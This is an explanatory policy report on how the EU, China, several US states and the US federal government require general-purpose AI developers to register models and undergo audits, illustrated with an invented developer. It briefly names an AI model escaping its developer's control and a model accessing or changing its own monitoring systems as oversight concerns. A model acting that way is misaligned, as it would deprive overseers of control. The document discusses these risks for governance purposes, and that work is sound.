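# Registration and Audit Requirements for General-Purpose AI: What They Involve and Who Carries Them Out

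## What registration and audit mean for general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data so that it can do many different tasks and other companies can build it into their products. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. Registration means that the company behind such a model files required information with a public authority that keeps a list. An audit is a structured check of a company, system or claim against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The European Union and China already require some companies to file. New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027, and a year later Illinois will become the first US state to require a yearly audit by an outside party.

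### From developer to user

Suppose a company called Larkfield has trained one model. It sells access to the public through a chat page, and to other companies, whose software sends requests to the model over the internet. Six thousand outside products use the model this way. One of them, made by a medical software firm, summarises patients' notes for hospital emergency departments. Larkfield's engineers also use the model to write code and to run experiments for its successor.

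Larkfield is the developer in this chain, and the note summariser is a product. The software firm and the hospital are deployers because they put the model to use. Larkfield is also a deployer when it runs the chat page or uses the model on its own code. The EU's AI Act uses different terms for some of these roles. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, Larkfield is the provider of a model, the software firm is the provider of an AI system, and the hospital is the deployer.

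An authority responsible for public safety would first ask for simple facts, such as who owns Larkfield, whom to call in an emergency and how much computing power went into the model. It would then ask harder questions, such as whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. If it could, the authority would ask what Larkfield has done about it and whether the safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them. It would also ask what has already gone wrong, and whether the model can access the systems that monitor it when it works inside Larkfield.

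Different people could check different answers. An official can compare the ownership details with company records. Outside testers can buy access and test the model, but they see only how it behaves with Larkfield's filters in place. The medical software firm knows what hospital staff ask of the summariser, while Larkfield may know only that requests came from the firm's account. Nobody outside Larkfield can see the work the model does inside the company unless Larkfield lets them in.

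### What each duty obliges someone to do

Notification is the lightest duty that laws use to get information from developers. The developer must tell an authority that something has happened, and the authority need not reply. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing a threshold of computing power, or of learning that it will, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the AI Act.

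In registration, the developer files the required details and corrects them when they change, and the authority maintains the register. New York and Illinois will require a filing of this kind, called a disclosure statement, from large developers. In Illinois, a developer must renew it every year and whenever the facts change materially, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*.

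A developer that needs a licence cannot lawfully launch until the authority decides to grant one. The current US administration has ruled out licensing for its own scheme. The White House's presidential order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that its section on frontier models authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

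The remaining terms concern checking. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and someone has to run the test and record the result. If a tester gives Larkfield's model 100 software flaws and the model exploits 37 of them, the tester has evaluated it. Deciding whether 37 is too many is a separate step that requires a criterion. Suppose Larkfield has published a promise to add safeguards before releasing any model that can exploit more than 20. An auditor uses that promise as the criterion, collects evidence on whether the test was sound and whether Larkfield added the safeguards, and reports whether the company kept its promise. The company has to give the auditor access to its records, and the auditor has to sign a conclusion.

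Certification goes one step further, in that the certifier declares that a thing meets a standard and normally has to withdraw the declaration if the thing stops meeting it. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft of a California bill would have had private bodies certify AI models and decertify those that fell short. A developer sued over an injury could have cited the certificate as grounds for presuming that it had taken reasonable care. Legislators removed both provisions before the bill passed.

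People use terms such as "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying together as third-party assessment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed that developers engage "independent evaluators". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), these evaluators would examine the models, read the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of the report's rigor. Examining the models is evaluation, but reviewing the report is much closer to auditing. Readers of a proposal should therefore check what the outsider must examine, against which criteria, and who receives the conclusion, rather than rely on the label.

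### Internal, customer and third-party audits

In an internal audit, Larkfield's own staff check whether its engineers followed the company's safety framework, its written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. These auditors know where the records are and can start right away, but they depend on Larkfield for their salaries.

In a customer audit, the medical software firm sends people to inspect Larkfield before renewing its contract. The firm has good reason to check closely how secure its data is and how often the service fails. It has much less reason to check whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon, since that would harm other people.

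A third-party auditor is someone other than the audited company or its customer. The Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, but warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend. Having an outsider run a poor test reveals little more than having the company run it.

A third-party auditor can be hired by the company it audits. Under the Illinois act, the developer retains the auditor who checks its compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. An authority can also do the checking with its own staff or experts. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to request access to a model for evaluations, which it lists in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

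### Why a model is harder to check than a drug or a lift

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the law should treat frontier models much as it treats other dangerous products. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he compares them with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which modern economies depend on but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants mandatory third-party testing and a power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. The comparison is fair about the stakes, but it is less helpful for deciding what inspectors should test.

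A drug regulator approves a medicine for a stated condition and dose, and an inspector can test a lift against the maximum load on its plate. European product law generalises this idea of checking a product against a stated use. The AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. That purpose also helps determine whether a later change is a "substantial modification" of the system. Larkfield's model has no such purpose, because its developer did not have emergency departments or the uses of the other 5,999 products in mind. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models.

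Older audits of algorithms were easier than audits of general-purpose AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes three well-known cases. An audit in the 1980s found that American Airlines' booking system put the airline's own flights at the top of the results, even when they were longer or more expensive. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over black ones, and the company later confirmed it. Each of these systems did one job, so outsiders could work out what a fair result would look like. With Larkfield, an auditor who spent only one day on each of the 6,000 products would need about 27 years, at 220 working days a year.

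Frequent updates make auditing harder. The chemical compound in a pill stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, but Larkfield changes its model every six weeks, releasing eight or nine versions between yearly audits. The public can learn little about the November version from a conclusion about the March one, unless the auditor has also examined how Larkfield tests and approves changes. Rapid change also makes it hard for lawmakers to write rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Ziosi wrote with colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which acting early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can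 follow. Amodei draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same speed, holding that the risks have already arrived and that transparency is no longer enough. The two disagree mostly about timing and about whether anyone yet knows which tests a model should pass.

Much of the risk also depends on the deployer. If the model leaves an allergy out of a patient's notes, someone may die, whereas a similar mistake in a video game only makes a character forget a line. The hospital can lower the risk by having a nurse check every summary against the original notes, and another customer can raise it by giving the model control of a bank account. Larkfield doesn't make these decisions and may never hear of them.

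Other dangers come from the model itself, whatever product uses it. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen can do so from a homework app if the safeguards fail. The three state laws concentrate on these dangers. Their definition of catastrophic risk, which Davis Wright Tremaine summarises, covers a model's contribution to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The routes to such an incident include weapons assistance, cyberattack and a model escaping its developer's control. This focus makes an authority's task manageable, because it can deal with a handful of developers instead of thousands of deployers. It also leaves the misread allergy largely to other law, such as medical regulation and liability.

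Finally, the developer holds most of the evidence. A laboratory can buy pills and analyse them, and an inspector can visit a lift, but Larkfield's model runs on the company's own servers, which also hold its training records, test results and logs of what it does for Larkfield's engineers. The company may use the model internally for months before anyone outside can buy access. Even then, outside testing has limits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that anyone can check whether a calculator adds correctly, but that it is nearly impossible to tell from an admissions algorithm's outputs alone how much it weighs essays against grades.

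Developers also have much of the technical expertise. According to Ziosi, California's law responds to this by relying on developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies some means to verify what they are told. How well this works depends on those means, because a regulator that can read only what the developer chose to write down can verify little.

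### The law in December 2026

The table shows the duties that fall on developers of general-purpose models. Most apply only above certain thresholds of computing power, capability or revenue.

| Jurisdiction | Registration duty | Audit duty | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission | No yearly outside audit; developers must evaluate these models, and the Commission can request access to test them | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
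| China | Companies must file public generative AI services that can influence public opinion | No yearly outside audit of models; a security assessment accompanies the filing | 15 August 2023 |
| California | None for developers, who must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | None | Transparency and reporting duties from 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement | None | 1 January 2027 |
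| Illinois | Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement | Yearly third-party audit of large frontier developers | Filing from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| US federal government | None; developers may offer models for government testing | None | No duty in force; order for a voluntary scheme signed 2 June 2026 |

EU legislators changed some of the AI Act's dates in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in sensitive uses or regulated products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products and 2 December 2027 for the others. It also confirms that enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began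 on 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates. The medical software firm may therefore have more time for its summariser, but Larkfield has no extra time for its model.

China's filing duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. The duty applies to services that companies offer to the public, so it doesn't cover models they use only internally.

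California has no register of AI developers, but from 1 January 2029 anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits must first register with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A companion law allows expert assessors to be designated, under a scheme that the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes as voluntary. Neither law requires Larkfield to hire an auditor or assessor.

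The US federal government has moved away from compulsory reporting. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which directed the government to collect reports from developers of the largest models, is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The June 2026 White House order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer that joins can give the government access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers in September. Until one of them becomes law, the three state laws are in essence the national framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*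 (2026).

If Larkfield is large enough for all these rules to apply and sells in Europe and the three states, it should by now have notified the Commission and published its safety framework in California. In January it will have to file disclosure statements with New York and Illinois. The Illinois audit duty begins in 2028. Larkfield does not have to file anything with the federal government.

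## Deciding which companies, models and uses must register

A government that wants a register must first decide whether to list companies, models, public services or programs built for sensitive uses. Larkfield will register with New York and Illinois as a company, but it notified the European Commission about one model. If it offered its chat page in China, it would have to file the page as a public service. Once the EU's rules for sensitive uses apply in December 2027, a customer that builds the model into a program for ranking job applicants will have to register that program. The government must then set a threshold, such as an amount of computing power or revenue, above which registration is required.

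### Company, model, service or use

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the state publishes a list of the companies that have filed. New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* is almost the same. After an incident, an official could use either register to find out whom to call at the company, but not how many frontier models it has, because neither law requires the company to list them. Both laws do require a new statement when a frontier model changes owner, even though the statement doesn't name models. The agencies could ask for a list of models, since both laws let them request further information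 on the form.

Each EU notification covers a single model, so the Commission can tell Larkfield's largest model from its smaller ones. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) recommends that national governments keep a database of frontier models and require developers to register each model before public deployment. It argues that governments could then identify which models a rule applies to and write new rules for models with particular capabilities. Its precedents include the EU's chemicals law, which requires suppliers to register each substance they make or import above one tonne a year. US medical device companies register their establishments and also list their devices, and an AI register could cover both companies and models in the same way. A list of models alone would leave out facts about the company, such as how well it protects its servers.

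China's filing duty covers only services offered to the public, so it suits a regulator that cares mainly about what people read and see. If Larkfield used a model internally for a year, the model would stay off the register until its release.

The EU will also have a database where companies register high-risk AI systems by intended purpose. An official could use it to find the programs that rank job applicants. But most of the 6,000 products built on Larkfield's model would not be in it, and a fault in the model could affect many of them at once. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU needs both approaches because the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

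The catastrophic risks covered by the state laws can arise through any product, or before any product exists, so an authority dealing with them needs to know at least the company and the model.

### What can trigger the duty

In 2024, California's governor asked a group of researchers for advice on frontier AI. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sorts possible triggers for a rule by what they measure: the developer, the cost of building the model, the model's properties, or its impact on the public. The report recommends choosing a trigger that fits the rule's purpose. It also advises lawmakers to consider how soon and how easily each quantity can be measured, and whether outsiders can check the result. Citing research on an earlier New York AI policy, it warns that a rule may have little effect if companies alone decide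 whether it covers them.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a measure of cost. The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market, and the developer must notify the Commission. The state laws start at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that disagreements about scope may seem small but have been major obstacles to past legislation.

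Before training begins, a developer can estimate from its plans how much computing power a model will use, so a law can apply before the model is finished. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier developer to include a company that has started training a model and intends to use enough computing power to exceed the law's threshold.

In New York and Illinois, the filing duty also depends on revenue. It applies only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. California's law uses the same figure, which legislators raised from $100 million to address opposition to the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Investment does not count as revenue, so a start-up that has raised $3 billion but has $40 million in revenue does not have to file, however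 large its model. It still has to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents.

Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against generic thresholds based on the developer's size. They noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be small by measures such as head count, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how a small company can build a hugely influential model. Such thresholds can also cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The states avoid this second problem by requiring both high revenue and high compute, but their thresholds can still miss small companies with influential models. The California Legislature acknowledged this in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), writing that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then require new legislation.

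The number of users is one measure of a model's impact. In the EU, one of the criteria for systemic risk is whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. If each of Larkfield's 6,000 outside products came from a different business, it would have 6,000 business users and fall short. Nobody can count users until a model is released, so this threshold comes too late to trigger a duty that should apply during training.

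A capability trigger is more directly related to the danger. Larkfield's model exploited 37 of the 100 software flaws in its test, and an authority could require registration for any model that exploits more than 20. But Larkfield can run the test only once it has a model to test. The authority would also have to specify how hard Larkfield must try to get the model to succeed, because a careless test could keep the model off the register. Bommasani and colleagues consider such triggers promising but say it is still unclear which evaluations are trustworthy enough.

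Finally, an authority can designate individual models. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations based on other evidence, including its size, training data, test results and users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that the numerical thresholds miss. However, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported from an internal document that the Commission had put off work on rules setting out the criteria for designation. The New York and Illinois laws give their agencies no express power to designate a developer below the thresholds. An early version of California's bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators replaced this power with annual recommendations from the state's technology department.

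### Working out the compute

The usual estimate of the operations needed to train a large language model is about 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it processes. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

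Suppose Larkfield's model has 400 billion active parameters and Larkfield trains it on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

"Active" matters because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If Larkfield's model had 2 trillion parameters in total, an official who used that figure instead of the active count would get an answer five times too high.

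The result is almost ten times the EU threshold and 4% below the state threshold. Larkfield then uses another 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores, bringing the total to 1.06 × 10^26. Both state laws count the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so Larkfield now has a frontier model.

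The European Commission's guidelines (2025) set out two ways to estimate compute. The calculation above uses the architecture-based approach, which starts from the model's design, while the hardware-based approach starts from the chips. If Larkfield used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and used 40% of that capacity on average, the chips would together perform 8 × 10^18 useful operations a second. The original training run would then take 12 million seconds, or about 139 days. An official could compare these figures with Larkfield's data centre bills.

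A small error near a threshold can change whether a developer must file. If the chips were actually 42% busy over the same 139 days, the hardware estimate for the original run would be 1.008 × 10^26, which is above the state threshold even without counting any reinforcement learning. An authority should therefore say which method takes precedence, or tell developers to file whenever either estimate exceeds the threshold.

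The table shows how the rules apply to Larkfield and four invented companies, assuming that all five do business in the EU and both states and that the Commission has designated none of their models.

| Company | Training operations | Revenue last year | Notifies the EU | Files in New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield, after reinforcement learning | 1.06 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Yes | Yes |
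| A rival that stops after the original training run | 9.6 × 10^25 | $2 billion | Yes | No |
| A well-funded start-up | 1.5 × 10^26 | $40 million | Yes | No |
| A supermarket chain with a small model of its own | 10^24 | $80 billion | No | No |
| A software firm that only uses Larkfield's model | None | $900 million | No | No |

### Modified and distilled models

Many companies fine-tune someone else's model, which means they train it further on their own material. The EU treats the result as a separate model with a new provider if fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission generally presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Larkfield's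 finished model, that threshold is about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. If the medical software firm fine-tuned the model on 20 billion tokens of clinical text, it would use 4.8 × 10^22 operations, about one seven-hundredth of the threshold.

The state laws are less clear. They add the original training run to the modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but they do not say whose operations count when different companies carry out the two steps. On one reading, a company that slightly fine-tunes Larkfield's model has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations in total. On another, each company counts only its own operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.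 That answers the question for most deployers, but not for a company that heavily retrains a model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for this case of 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, according to the California State Assembly. New York's agency could settle the question through its power to make rules implementing the state's law.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's outputs, is harder to deal with. The smaller model can acquire similar abilities at a fraction of the cost. Suppose Larkfield's model generates 10 trillion tokens of training text for a model with 30 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the EU threshold. Generating the text takes another 8 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter per token. Even if an authority counted both,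 the total of 9.8 × 10^24 would be just below the threshold.

According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version of New York's law covered models distilled from frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment, which brought the law closer to California's, contains no such rule. A large developer that distils its own frontier model is already on the register as a company. Other companies that distil a frontier model, with or without its developer's consent, can stay off the register if they never cross the compute threshold themselves.

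### Open weights and foreign developers

A developer can publish its model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy. The New York and Illinois laws define deploying a frontier model as making it available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. This definition covers publishing the weights, and neither law exempts open models from filing. Larkfield would stay on the register if it published its weights, but a company that only hosted a copy would not have to register. The register would not show officials who runs the copies or whether someone has removed the safeguards. Larkfield might not know either, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments may need other ways to monitor the market for open models.

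Foreign developers have the same duties if their models reach the jurisdiction. New York's law applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, wherever it has its headquarters. The law's definition of a "person" covers companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so a foreign government's laboratory appears to fall outside the law. In the EU, a model's developer keeps its obligations when another company builds the model into a product sold there, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

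An authority may struggle to make a company register if the company has no office or assets in the jurisdiction. McKernon and colleagues propose requiring third parties that use frontier models to check that those models are registered. A hospital in Chicago would then have a reason to ask its software supplier whether a foreign model is registered, even if Illinois could not easily penalise the developer.

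### Internal use and frequent updates

A model that only Larkfield's own engineers use is not "deployed" under the state laws, because no third party has access to it. Larkfield must still file, because the duty also applies to developing or operating a frontier model in the state. Large developers must also send both states summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that trained and used a model entirely in other states, with no customers in New York or Illinois, would fall outside both laws.

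The EU position on internal models is less certain, because the Act's duties for models generally begin when a developer places a model on the EU market. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exempt some models used for purely internal processes, but they also state that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Act would be easier to apply to internal models if its articles covered them explicitly.

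Larkfield releases updates every six weeks, which raises the question of when a changed model becomes a new one. This hardly matters for the state filings, because the company is already on the list. It matters more for the reports that the states require developers to publish with each new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so large developers largely set this standard themselves.

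According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the EU guidelines treat development as a lifecycle. The developer's later work on a model therefore does not automatically create a new one. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable members. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. Larkfield could then have a single family entry for its eight or nine versions.

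Developers also have to keep adding the compute they spend on updates after release to the model's total. If Larkfield had skipped the large round of reinforcement learning and instead spent 2 × 10^24 operations on each update, its model would have crossed the state threshold with the third update, about four months after release.

### Whether compute is still a good measure

Critics of the EU threshold say it now covers too many models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded the higher state threshold of 10^26 operations.

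More efficient training creates the opposite problem. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After one year, a rival could match Larkfield's model with about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, well below the state threshold. After three years, it would need only 3.9 × 10^24, which is also below the EU threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore require developers to register ordinary large models but miss smaller ones that are as dangerous as those legislators had in mind.

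Models can also become more capable without further training if they do more reasoning for each answer. Larkfield's model uses about 8 × 10^11 operations to produce one token. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, and a reply that follows 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as many. None of these operations count towards the thresholds, although the longer process may solve a problem that the shorter one cannot. The state definition partly answers this objection by counting the reinforcement learning that developers use to teach models to reason, but it does not count the extra computing that a customer later buys for a difficult task.

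Bommasani and colleagues list further weaknesses. Models that handle different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute. Training compute also does not measure how widely people use a model or for what. They conclude that governments should not rely on compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve closer attention.

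There are good reasons to keep compute as a trigger for registration. Established methods exist for estimating it, developers know it early, and data centre operators may be able to confirm it. Registering a harmless model takes little work when the duty is only to file a form, and tens of models may come from far fewer companies. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, because the authority may not know whom to call when something goes wrong. Lowering the threshold would reduce that risk but not remove it, since a distilled model can fall below any practical threshold.

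A register therefore also needs a way to add developers based on other evidence, such as test results or a serious incident. The EU formally has this power, but the states would have to amend their laws to get it. California could make changes sooner than the others because its technology department must recommend updates every year. In *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed which companies the law should cover among the choices California faces in implementing it.

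## What a registration contains and how it is kept accurate

The disclosure statement that Larkfield must file with New York and Illinois in January 2027 is short enough for one employee to complete in an afternoon. It covers the company, its offices, its owners and three contacts, but not how Larkfield trained its model or what the model can do. The EU instead collects facts about models, as the US federal government tried to do until January 2025. Researchers have proposed registers that would hold both kinds of information. Longer entries would give officials more to act on, but someone would have to check them and keep them up to date.

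### What developers file now

The two state statements are almost the same. The New York General Business Law and the text that the Illinois General Assembly enacted both require a large frontier developer to give every name it does business under and the addresses of its headquarters and each office in the state. It must also name a first, second and third contact, the first of whom is responsible for receiving government inquiries about the law.

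Which owners a developer must disclose depends on whether its shares trade publicly. A privately held developer lists everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more. Suppose Larkfield's two founders own 22% and 15%, and three investors own 12%, 8% and 6%. Larkfield lists all five while it is private, but may have nobody to list once it goes public. Officials could still find its large shareholders in another register, because US securities law requires holders of more than 5% of a public company to report their stakes.

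Developers must renew the statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. Both states also require a new statement when a frontier model changes owner or the information changes materially, but neither law defines a material change. If Larkfield's first contact resigns in March 2027 and the company decides that one name out of three is immaterial, Illinois could have the wrong name on file for ten months and New York for 22. Each agency prescribes its own form, so each could prevent this by stating on the form that any change of contact is material.

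The filers share the cost of running each scheme. Illinois divides its estimated costs for the year, plus any earlier shortfall, among them pro rata, and New York does much the same. Neither law specifies whether a developer's share depends on its revenue or only on the number of filers. If Illinois spent $3 million and divided it equally among eight developers, each would pay $375,000. A ninth filer would cut that to about $333,000, so registered companies have a small financial reason to report a rival that has not filed.

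State officials learn about the models themselves from separate documents. In Illinois, a developer that releases a frontier model must publish a transparency report listing the release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They send the state periodic summaries of risk from internal use as well. In New York, these summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Neither law makes these documents part of the register, so an official who wanted a full picture of Larkfield would have to put them together.

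In the EU, a developer's notification must include the information that shows its model has reached the threshold. For Larkfield, this is its calculation of training compute. Most of the detail is in the technical documentation. The developer keeps this up to date but hands it over only when a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, requests it. Annex XI of the AI Act lists the contents, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training process, the type and origin of the data, the compute and the energy use. For a model with systemic risk, the developer adds its evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

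Under President Biden's 2023 order, as McKernon and colleagues describe it, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would report their training activities and plans, how they protected the training process, who owned the model's weights, and the results of adversarial tests. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that the order did not specify which tests to run, so officials might have struggled to compare two companies' results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers report every quarter and include their plans for the next six months. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

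| | New York | Illinois | EU, models with systemic risk | US federal order, 2023 to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Names, offices, owners, three contacts | Same | No ownership field in the Act | Owners of the model's weights |
| Model | Nothing | Nothing | Compute in the notification; architecture, size, data and energy use in the documentation | Training activities and plans; protection of training and weights |
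| Tests | Nothing | Nothing | Evaluation results, in the documentation | Results of adversarial tests |
| Updates | Every two years, and after a material change or a change of model owner | Every year, and after the same events | One notification per model; developer keeps documentation current | Quarterly, in the 2024 proposal |
| Public part | List of filers, without contacts | List of filers, without contacts | List of models | None |

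China's algorithm register, which predates these, collects basic details such as the provider's name and field of application, along with the provider's assessment of its own algorithm. Providers must file within ten days of making the algorithm public.

### What a fuller entry would add

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers confidentially disclose each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would keep the weights and data files. At the time, governments knew only what companies chose to reveal, and companies could only guess what their competitors were building. Hadfield's 2026 paper adds the tests the developer has run and what it knows about the model's risks. The 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues is the most detailed. Hadfield is an author of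 all three, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

McKernon and colleagues would include a field only if it serves a stated purpose, and would have developers report what they already know instead of running new tests. Each version of a model would have its own name and a status, such as on the market or withdrawn. If a hospital complained about a dangerous summary, an investigator could then work out which of Larkfield's eight or nine versions a year had produced it.

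A model's parameter count, amount of training data and compute together give a rough idea of how capable it is. McKernon and colleagues chose these measures because they considered direct tests of capability inadequate in 2024. They would require the reported total parameter count and compute to be within 10% of the true values, and the reported number of training tokens to be within 5%. Officials also need a short description of the architecture to interpret these numbers, since a model may use only some of its parameters for each token. The description should be detailed enough for an expert to tell the model apart from similar ones, but not detailed enough to copy it.

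For training data, the developer would tick categories such as text, labelled images of people, genetic sequences and data on the toxicity of chemicals. If a developer ticked genetic sequences, the authority would know to involve a biologist. Hadfield would also have the authority collect the sources of the data. McKernon and colleagues leave them out at first, because developers treat their sources as a commercial advantage and fear copyright lawsuits. Categories are enough for an authority concerned with weapons and cyberattacks, but one that also had to enforce copyright would need the sources.

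The developer would also state whether it has published the weights, the training data or the source code. If officials find a dangerous ability in a model that runs only on Larkfield's servers, Larkfield can switch it off, but if it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

Location is the clearest example of a field that could do harm. A data centre's address would help an inspector, but it would also help a saboteur or a spy. McKernon and colleagues therefore ask for the total capacity of the computers and the name of any cloud provider, but not the address. They do ask how the developer protects the weights. This information is also sensitive, but an authority can't judge the risk of theft without it.

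Developers would report the methods and results of the evaluations they have already run, including successful attempts to get around the safeguards. They would also describe how they monitor for misuse after release and what prompts them to respond. An authority could see from these fields what a company has looked for. If Larkfield left the biological weapons field blank, it might not have run a test in that area. That would be useful to know, even though it wouldn't show what the model can do.

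McKernon and colleagues would collect all this information only before public release, so a model that Larkfield used only internally would have no entry. The US advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the federal government to be able to see internally deployed frontier models and the growing automation of AI research. An internal-use field in Larkfield's entry could record what the model does inside the company and whether it can change the systems that monitor it.

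### Who should see an entry

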